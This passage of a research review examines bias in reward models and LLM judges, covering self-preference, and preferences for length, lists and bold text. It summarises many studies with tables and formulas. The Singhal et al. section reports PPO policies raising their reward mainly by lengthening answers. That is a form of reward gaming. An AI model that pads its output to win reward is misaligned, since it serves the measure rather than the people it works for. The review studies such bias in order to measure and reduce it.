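| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
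|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B (Llama 3.1) | 1.43 | 1.86 | 2.09 | 1.59 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B (Gemma 2) | 1.85 | 2.08 | 2.89 | 2.15 |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 1.33 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 1.60 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 0.76 |

Skywork's Llama-based reward model started from the same Llama 3.1 8B Instruct checkpoint as the second policy, yet it helped Qwen2.5 7B slightly more than it helped that policy. This is evidence against a general rule that the reward model has to share the policy's lineage. Both InternLM reward models helped the InternLM policy most, but that policy belongs to a later generation than the reward models, so similar training data could explain the result just as well as related weights.

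All four policies had also finished post-training before the experiment, whereas Tülu's SFT checkpoint had received no preference training. PPO can improve a policy more at that stage, so the choice of reward model may matter more than it does for a finished chatbot.

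## Self-preference in LLM judges before and after post-training

Reward models favor their backbone's text only slightly. Self-preference is easier to interpret in prompted judges, because they aren't trained on separate preference data for judging. But most studies have used only post-trained judges, so they can't show whether post-training causes self-preference. Researchers also disagree about how much of the measured preference is a bias.

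### Recognition or familiarity

One early explanation was that models favour their own text because they recognize it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked it in separate prompts which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the recognition accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

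Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same trend. But training for recognition also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices, which could have pushed both scores away from 50% together. When the summaries were given false labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring whichever summary was labelled as theirs on one of the two news datasets, but the labels made no clear difference on the other. Swapping the order of the summaries also reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

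Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. One study used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two chatbots, and checked how often six open models agreed with the people's choices. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself.

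The same study found the largest self-preference in GPT-4, which agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 pairs, so errors by the human raters could have a large effect on the remaining 278. If raters chose the worse answer one time in ten, GPT-4's answer would actually be better in about 217 of those 278 pairs. The study's perplexity analysis leaves out GPT-4 because OpenAI doesn't provide the necessary probabilities.

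If familiarity causes self-preference, pretrained judges should already show it, because any language model tends to give its own text a high probability. If the cause is recognition, a judge probably needs to have learned what its own answers look like, which is more likely to happen in post-training.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested Llama 3 8B before and after post-training. They showed the Instruct version one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. The model distinguished its own texts from human ones with 52% to 66% accuracy on four datasets, and the result was significant on three. The pretrained version, tested on its own texts, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. Post-training must account for the difference, but it may only have taught the model to answer such a question.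 The Instruct version also had trouble distinguishing its texts from those of other chatbots when the texts were the same length, so it may recognize chatbot writing in general rather than its own writing in particular.

Familiarity doesn't fully explain the results either. Ackerman and Panickssery found correlations of at most 0.16 between perplexity and the model's claims of authorship. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which would mean that perplexity accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similarly low perplexity. Self-preference remained clear on programming tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no self-preference), but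 almost vanished on health questions, at 1.03. On the programming tasks, it was strongest for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

### Comparing a judge with a panel

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Its DBG score ("difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those answers. A positive score suggests self-preference.

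The derivation treats the judge's score for an answer as its true quality plus a bonus if the judge wrote it. With $\delta$ for the difference in quality, $b$ for the bonus and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, the score averaged over prompts is

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

If the two answers are equally good, a bonus of 0.4 raises the judge's chance of picking its own by 9.9 points, from 50% to 59.9%. If its own answer is better by 2, the same bonus raises the chance by only 3.6 points, from 88.1% to 91.7%. The score therefore shrinks as the quality gap grows, even if the bias stays the same. The experiments count only which answer wins each comparison, so a bonus of 0.4 changes the result only if the other answer is better by less than 0.4.

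Chen, Wang and colleagues tested pretrained and post-trained judges on 500 prompts from each of three datasets. The table gives some of their results for AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the model in the second column.

| Judge | Compared with | DBG score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 0.2 |
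| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 2.1 |

The paper concludes that self-preference is present after pretraining, that post-training doesn't make it worse, and that larger judges have less of it. If that is right, developers can't avoid it by choosing a backbone that has only been pretrained. But nearly all the large scores in the table could come from poor judgment rather than self-preference.

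### What a coin flip would score

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave its own answers an 82.0% win rate against the pretrained version's. Its DBG score, the difference between that rate and the panel's, was 0.2, so the panel must have given its answers 81.8% and the pretrained model's 18.2%. The pretrained judge picked its own answers 43.8% of the time, 25.6 points more than the panel did. A judge choosing at random would have picked them 50% of the time and scored 31.8.

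Random errors have the opposite effect on the Instruct judge, lowering its score. Its answers were usually better, so choosing at random would give it a score of −31.8. Its actual score of 0.2 could mean that it judged fairly, or that self-preference and random errors cancelled out. Random errors also affect the comparison by size, since a tiny model that can't tell good answers from bad ones will overrate its own when the other answers come from a 70B model.

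The pretrained judges also used a different prompt, which included two worked examples of the task. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested such examples on post-trained judges and found that win rates changed by at most four points. The examples are therefore unlikely to explain a 25-point gap, but this test provides little evidence of how well a pretrained model judges. Qwen3 4B Base predicted GPT-5.4's ratings fairly well after a few examples, so pretrained judges aren't necessarily guessing. Researchers could test how well the pretrained judges perform by having them compare two answers by other models and measuring how often they agree with the panel.

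All three panel members are post-trained chatbots and may undervalue the rougher style of a pretrained model. That would increase the pretrained judge's score even if that judge were fair. Human raters agreed with the panel on 74 of 100 comparisons, but both answers in each comparison came from Instruct models, so these comparisons don't test the panel on pretrained text.

The scores also depend on the choice of panel members. In a separate experiment without DeepSeek-V3 on the panel, the pretrained 70B Llama scored 3.3 instead of 0.4, and the 8B model 18.7 instead of 21.6. Removing one panel member moved each score by 2.9 points, enough to change a result from almost no self-preference to a little.

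### Evenly matched models

Random errors have less effect when both models write equally good answers, because the panel's win rate is then already close to 50%. The Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B come close, with panel win rates of about 48% and 52%. Chen, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained versions of both models on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat. The table compares the three stages. (The paper's text calls the first pair "Instruct", but its description of the experiment only makes sense if they are the pretrained models.)

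| Stage | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| After SFT on UltraChat | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Developer's Instruct version | 6.1 | 7.6 |

The official post-training seems to have lowered self-preference in Llama and raised it in Qwen, which weakens the general conclusion that post-training doesn't make self-preference worse. However, the rise in Qwen could be due to chance, because with 500 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about two points. The pretrained Llama's score is also uncertain. If the panel gave that model's answers a 39.5% win rate, a judge choosing at random would also score 10.5.

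Adding the two scores in each row removes the panel from the calculation, because its two win rates always add up to 100%. The sum is 12.6 for the pretrained models and 13.7 for the official Instruct versions, but only 3.2 after both models had trained on UltraChat. Post-training on the same data brought the judges' verdicts closer together, while the companies' separate post-training left them about as far apart as before. Chen, Wang and colleagues think the self-preference that remained after UltraChat may come from pretraining.

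A comparison of three models built on Qwen2.5 32B also isolates the effect of post-training. When compared with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the standard Qwen Instruct model had a DBG score of 2.6, a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had 4.8, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ had 0.6. These differences are too small to rank the training methods. QwQ also had little room for a high score, because the panel already preferred its answers 92.4% of the time.

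Writing style probably also contributes to self-preference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in an "attractive" style, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 for the pretrained 8B Llama and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. A humorous style lowered Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score from 8.4 to 5.9. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared numerical representations of the texts to check that the content was unchanged, but they didn't check whether the rewriting had improved the weaker model's answers. If it had, the panel's win rates would have moved closer to 50%, which would have lowered the score of even a judge that chose at random.

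### When preferring one's own answer is a mistake

No panel is needed when questions have known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 post-trained judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, and the team examined cases where exactly one answer was correct. They call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate when that answer is correct and harmful when it is incorrect.

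Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer on the mathematics questions, it was right 96.6% of the time. Such a high percentage doesn't rule out bias, because a strong model will usually be right when it disagrees with a weaker one. If a model gave the only correct answer in 90% of these disagreements and always chose its own answer, 90% of its self-preference would count as legitimate.

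Qwen2.5 72B chose its own mathematics answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other was right. Larger models generally did this more often than smaller ones, the opposite of the trend in *Beyond the Surface*. Chen, Wei and colleagues warn that stronger models may be overconfident in their own mistakes, which would fit the worse calibration seen after post-training.

A model that solves a problem incorrectly is also likely to misjudge wrong answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance of beating the correct one, and another model's wrong answer a 52% chance. Only the 8-point difference can come from self-preference.

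They applied this control to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons, and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The percentage is low partly because the earlier studies' method assigns 50% self-preference to a judge that splits its votes evenly between a good answer and its own bad one. The remaining bias can be large. On factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points more than other models' wrong answers.

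The control also changes the conclusion about size. Roytburg and colleagues used the answers and panel verdicts that Chen, Wang and colleagues published. The table covers the cases where the panel preferred the answer from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Judge | Average probability given to its own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 49.8 | −0.2 |
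| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 35.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chooses almost at random and shows no preference for its own text. The larger judges make fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes favour their own answers. This confirms that the very high DBG scores of small models mostly measured poor judgment.

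Roytburg and colleagues didn't test pretrained judges, so the score of 25.6 for pretrained Llama 3.1 8B still lacks this control. They did test its Instruct version as a judge between its own answers and the pretrained model's. When the panel preferred the pretrained model's answer, the Instruct judge favoured its own by 11.6 points more than it favoured comparable answers by other models. It therefore seems to have some self-preference that its DBG score of 0.2 didn't show. The two stages can't be compared fairly until someone runs the same control on the pretrained judge.

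The control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad, so the judge may have a good reason to prefer its own. Limiting the comparison to models of similar accuracy gave consistent results, so this is less of a concern. Differences in quality may matter more for the summaries from the first study of self-recognition, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points *less* than other models' worse summaries. Those other models were newer, such as DeepSeek-V3 for GPT-4, and may have written better summaries. These tests also used only 59 to 173 examples each.

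The studies also differ on whether reasoning before a verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. With the control, the effect was inconsistent, and the Qwen judges tended to get worse when they reasoned first. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B's excess preference for its own wrong answers was 9.4 points without reasoning and 18.9 with it.

### Answers of equal quality

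In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 models favored their own answers over others of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the models' answers to 100 prompts, and the team paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Each model then judged pairs containing its own answer, in both orders. The team measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

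Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for the baseline, a difference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most, at −22.9 points. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences in both directions. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than other judges did, and GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. Nearly every model assigns high probability to its own text, so judging high-probability text does not automatically produce self-preference.

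Subtracting the baseline probably does not remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline counts every pair twice, with each answer taking a turn as the designated one, so a preference for longer answers cancels out of the baseline and is not subtracted from the judge's score. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would choose its own answer 100% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. It would appear extremely biased towards itself even if it judged only by length.

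Some of the 20 judges share a pretrained network but have different post-training, although Yang and colleagues don't compare them to study its effect. The two versions of Qwen3 235B, one of which was trained for extended reasoning, differ by only 3.4 points, which is close to the margin of error. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and R1-0528 differ by 12.1 points. V3-0324 slightly favoured its own answers, while R1-0528 favoured other models' answers, which suggests that post-training can change the direction of a judge's preference. However, R1-0528 gave the same verdict in both answer orders on only about 21% of the pairs written by other models, so some of the difference may come from its sensitivity to order.

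### Judges and models trained on their text

Self-preference can extend to models that have learned from the judge's writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B separately on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the resulting "student" models.

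With $\text{WR}(i,j)$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student trained on model $i$'s answers, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

where $\text{AVG}(i,j)$ is the average of $\text{WR}(i,i)$ and $\text{WR}(i,j)$. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. The score compares two judges' opinions of the same student, so a student's quality alone can't produce a high score. The table shows the averages over two benchmarks.

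| Judges and sources of training answers | Mistral 7B students (%) | Qwen2.5 14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Both pairs of judges that included Gemini clearly favoured their own students, but GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no such preference when paired with each other. Perhaps these two already had similar preferences, or training on their answers gave the students similar styles.

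The three Mistral students share a pretrained network, as do the three Qwen students, so the features the judges favoured must have come from the students' SFT data. This doesn't show where the judges got their preferences. Smaller students caused more leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues think this may be because these students mainly learn repeated surface features such as format. Leakage was strongest on subjective questions. The judges had difficulty detecting leakage, so a judge may not need to recognize its own style to favour it.

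The study also covers judges less closely related to the model that supplied the training answers. In an "inheritance" relationship, developers built one model from the other. In a "family" relationship, both models belong to the same series, such as different sizes of GPT. Leakage increased with the closeness of the relationship and with the proportion of synthetic answers in the training data. Because "inheritance" includes both fine-tuning another model's weights and training a different network on its answers, the finding can't show whether preferences pass through weights or through text. That distinction determines whether changing the backbone would help.

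Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour other models in their family. *MLLM‑as‑a‑Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* examined 1.29 million scores for image captions from 12 multimodal models. Within some families, models favoured each other's captions, possibly because they reused the component that connects images to the language model and had overlapping training data. However, Roytburg and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they excluded wrong answers by the judge's relatives from their baseline. If judges had favoured their relatives almost as much as themselves, the exclusion should have made self-preference look noticeably larger.

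## Preferences for length and formatting

Length and formatting are easier to study than self-preference because a researcher can pad an answer or strip out its bold text while leaving the content almost unchanged. Deciding what counts as a bias is harder, because longer answers are often more complete and people like lists for good reasons. Researchers therefore hold correctness fixed, or compare the evaluator's choices with people's.

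### Length in early RLHF

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models built on Llama 7B with three preference datasets and used each model for PPO. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to questions, and Stack uses upvotes on technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, under prompts meant to make one better than the other.

On WebGPT, PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Comparing answers of similar length from before and after training left only 2% of the increase in reward. The same comparison left 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

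They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained with the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. LLM judges made these comparisons and may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced even longer text than the formula did on both datasets and won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

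To find the source of the length preference, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs of answers from the data until the longer answer won as often as it lost at any given difference in length.

| Dataset | Pairs where the longer answer won (%) | Reward–length correlation | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after balancing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7 | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
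| Stack | 59.6 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0 | 61.9 |
| RLCD | 63.1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0 | 73.1 |

The backbone stayed the same, so the preference data must have caused most of the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack. However, the balanced WebGPT model was barely better than chance, so it may have learned little. On RLCD the correlation remained. The cause could be the backbone or some other property of the better answers, such as detail, that tends to come with length.

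In the WebGPT labels, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward followed length closely. The reward models had low confidence on most training pairs. Where their confidence was high, they usually scored the longer answer higher, even when the shorter one was labelled better. The models may therefore have learned most of their preference for length from a few easy pairs.

### Padded answers to mathematics problems

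Fein and colleagues also tested the five reward models from their style experiment for sensitivity to length, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the team picked one correct answer (171 words on average) and one incorrect answer (184 words). They then told Llama to rewrite the correct answer at two or three times the length, and the padded versions averaged 477 words. A reward model that judges only correctness should prefer both correct versions to the incorrect answer equally often.

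| Reward model | Short correct answer preferred to incorrect (%) | Padded correct answer preferred to incorrect (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

In this test, DeBERTa can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length. It does well when the correct answer is padded because it scores longer text higher. The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama chose the incorrect answer over the short correct one 19% of the time, and over the padded correct one 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues think that developers overcorrected when they curated preference data to remove the older bias toward long answers.

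The two 8B Skywork models share their preference data, so the 6.4-point difference between their changes is a rough estimate of the backbone's effect. AllenAI-Llama and Skywork-Llama, which share a backbone but not preference data, differ by 17.5 points. As with sensitivity to style, the data and training recipe seem to matter more than the backbone, although each comparison again involves only one pair of models.

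Like other comparisons of Llama with Qwen, the estimate of 6.4 points can't show which stage of training the difference comes from. It could also be distorted because Llama wrote all the answers, and Skywork-Llama may penalize padding less when it is in the style of its own backbone. That seems unlikely to matter much, since AllenAI-Llama has the same backbone and penalized the padding most. Mistakes introduced by the rewrites could also distort the estimate, since a reward model should score those rewrites lower.

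Size doesn't explain the difference between the two 8B models, but it could affect other comparisons. DeBERTa is much smaller than both, and it is also older and trained on different data. But Skywork-Qwen 0.6B is also small, and it penalized padding about as much as the 8B version, so small size alone doesn't make a reward model favour long answers.

### Length in ordinary answers

A reward model that penalizes padding doesn't always penalize ordinary long answers. Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length on existing text. For RewardBench 2, they pooled answers to different prompts. For AlpacaEval and GSM8K, they had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation within each set of 64.

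| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, within prompts | GSM8K, within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

On GSM8K, the newer models' scores were almost uncorrelated with natural variation in length, even though these models had penalized the padded rewrites. They may be penalizing repetition and needless explanation rather than length itself. On AlpacaEval's everyday requests, the three Skywork models tended to score longer answers slightly higher. These correlations don't control for quality, so some of that preference may be justified.

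Among responses to the same prompt, Skywork-Llama favoured length slightly more than Skywork-Qwen 8B did, which fits its milder penalty for padding. The pooled figures show the reverse, but their margins of error overlap. Any preference for length that the backbone contributes here is small.

### The same preference data on six backbones

RM-Bench varies length and formatting together, presenting correct and incorrect answers in several styles, from brief text to long text with Markdown formatting. In the easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted. In the normal ones, both answers have the same style, and in the hard ones, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted. A reward model that favours length and formatting will do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

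Liu and colleagues reported these scores for their Skywork V2 reward models. The table pairs Llama and Qwen backbones of similar size.

| Backbone | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Fall in log-odds, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 2.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 1.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 1.71 |
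| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.58 |

Of the two largest models, the Llama model loses 10.5 points of accuracy between the easy and hard comparisons, and the Qwen model loses 21.8. But the Llama model is much better at recognizing the correct answer when the styles match, so even if both models gave rich style the same bonus, it would reverse fewer of the Llama model's verdicts.

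The last column roughly corrects for this. It converts each accuracy $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the scale on which the Bradley-Terry formula adds and subtracts rewards. On this scale, the 8B models respond almost equally to style, and the smaller pairs are close too. The conversion treats all comparisons as equally difficult, so small differences mean little. Still, the backbone family seems to have had almost no effect on the preference for style after training on this much data. Model size had a modest effect, with the smallest models responding most to style.

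The backbone may matter more when there is less training data. Skywork's earlier Llama and Gemma reward models were trained on far fewer preference pairs. When the incorrect answer had the richer style, the Llama model scored 25 points lower than when the styles matched, and the Gemma model scored 30 points lower. When the correct answer had the richer style, the Gemma model gained 17 points but the Llama model lost 4. A simple preference for rich style can't explain that 4-point loss, and the Gemma backbone is more than three times as large as the Llama one, so comparing the two models doesn't give a clean estimate of inheritance.

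### Imbalances in the preference data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people and with the models' training data. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs, two built on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3. They studied features including length, structure (mainly lists), jargon and vagueness, which they defined as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

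For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to reduce the feature. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so any general effect of GPT-4o's rewriting should largely cancel out. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged most of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required technical knowledge.

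The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. They preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people did so at about the same rate, so a strong preference for lists can accurately reflect what people like.

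The team then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer contained a list, it was labelled the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Training on these imbalances could lead a reward model to favour both features.

Imbalance is a weaker explanation for length. The correlation between length and the label was about the same in the training sample as in the human judgments of the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter answer. Across all the features, including sycophancy, the average correlation was −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the reward models' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify subtle patterns in their training data. That would fit Singhal and colleagues' finding about a few easy pairs, but the preference for length could also have come from the backbone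 and not been removed by the data.

The four reward models share preference data but not backbones, so comparing them could have helped distinguish these explanations. However, the paper reports only their average. Two of the four are also Generalizable Reward Models, whose training method may preserve more of the backbone's preferences.

The team fine-tuned the models on 1,000 extra preference pairs in which the rejected answer had been artificially lengthened, and the rate at which they chose longer answers fell by 15 points. Their agreement with people on individual pairs rose by only 3 points, well within the margin of error. The models' overall preference for longer answers had weakened, but they were not much better at identifying when people wanted a longer answer.

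### Bold text and lists

A cleaner test removes a feature from the preference data. If the reward model still favours it, the labels can't have taught that preference directly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Lists to Emojis* with UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. They deleted every example containing bold text or lists and used the rest to train a reward model built on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They tested it on 200 pairs of answers for each feature, identical except that only one had the formatting.

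The reward model preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. With 200 pairs, the result for bold text is only just distinguishable from chance. That preference may come from the backbone, or from something in the remaining data that resembles emphasis. The result for lists is more informative because Llama 3 8B Instruct often uses lists in its own answers, yet the reward model built on it showed no preference for them, so a backbone's writing habits don't necessarily become preferences in the reward model's scores.

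The team then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the formatting. The percentages give the size of these additions relative to the original data.

| Added pairs | Bold preferred (%) | Lists preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

Adding about 100 pairs to the original 71,600 was enough to create a clear preference for lists. The backbone may have made this possible by already encoding formatting strongly. Fein and colleagues' results for length are consistent with this. In the four newer reward models, a simple linear classifier could separate padded from short answers almost perfectly using the final hidden state. But they tested finished reward models, so they can't tell how much of this encoding came from the backbone.

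Even the reward model trained without formatted examples increased a policy's use of bold text and lists. Zhang and colleagues used the reward model to rank answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already used both heavily, and then trained Llama on the rankings with DPO. A weak preference in a reward model can therefore strengthen a tendency that the policy already has.

### Before and after instruction tuning

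No study appears to have measured length or format bias in the same network before and after instruction tuning, whether the network is used as a reward model's backbone or as a judge. Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models on successive checkpoints of one lineage but reported only accuracy. Fein and colleagues say they didn't examine how much of a bias base models learn during RLHF. So there is no direct evidence that a backbone acquires its preference for long or heavily formatted answers during alignment training.

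The DeBERTa reward model shows that a strong preference for length can arise without an aligned backbone. Its backbone was never tuned to follow instructions or please raters, yet it favoured length more than any of the newer reward models. Alignment training could still contribute to the preference in reward models built on other backbones.

The missing experiment would take fairly little work, because Malik and colleagues have already trained reward models on each stage of the Tülu 3 lineage. Scoring the short and padded mathematics answers with reward models trained on the same preference data would show whether their response to padding changes with the stage they were built on. The answers should come from an unrelated language model, to avoid confusing a preference for length with self-preference.

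### Labels written by an aligned judge

Alignment training can also influence a reward model through its training labels, not only through its backbone. When an LLM judge labels the preference data, the reward model learns the judge's preferences, even if the two models share no weights.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in existing datasets. In chatbot conversations judged by users, the preferred answers were on average 20% longer than the others (192 words versus 160). In comparisons judged by GPT-4, they were 36% longer (325 versus 239). The two datasets contain different answers, so the gap isn't purely a difference between judges. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogue systems, measured a length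 bias of 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for people.

Links and emojis could help to trace a judge's influence, because GPT-4 favoured both and people did not. Zephyr was trained with DPO on GPT-4's UltraFeedback labels, and its implicit reward favoured answers with links 58% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say this matches the pattern in its training data. But the preference is weak, and the reward favoured answers with emojis just 26.5% of the time, so copying the judge is only part of the explanation.

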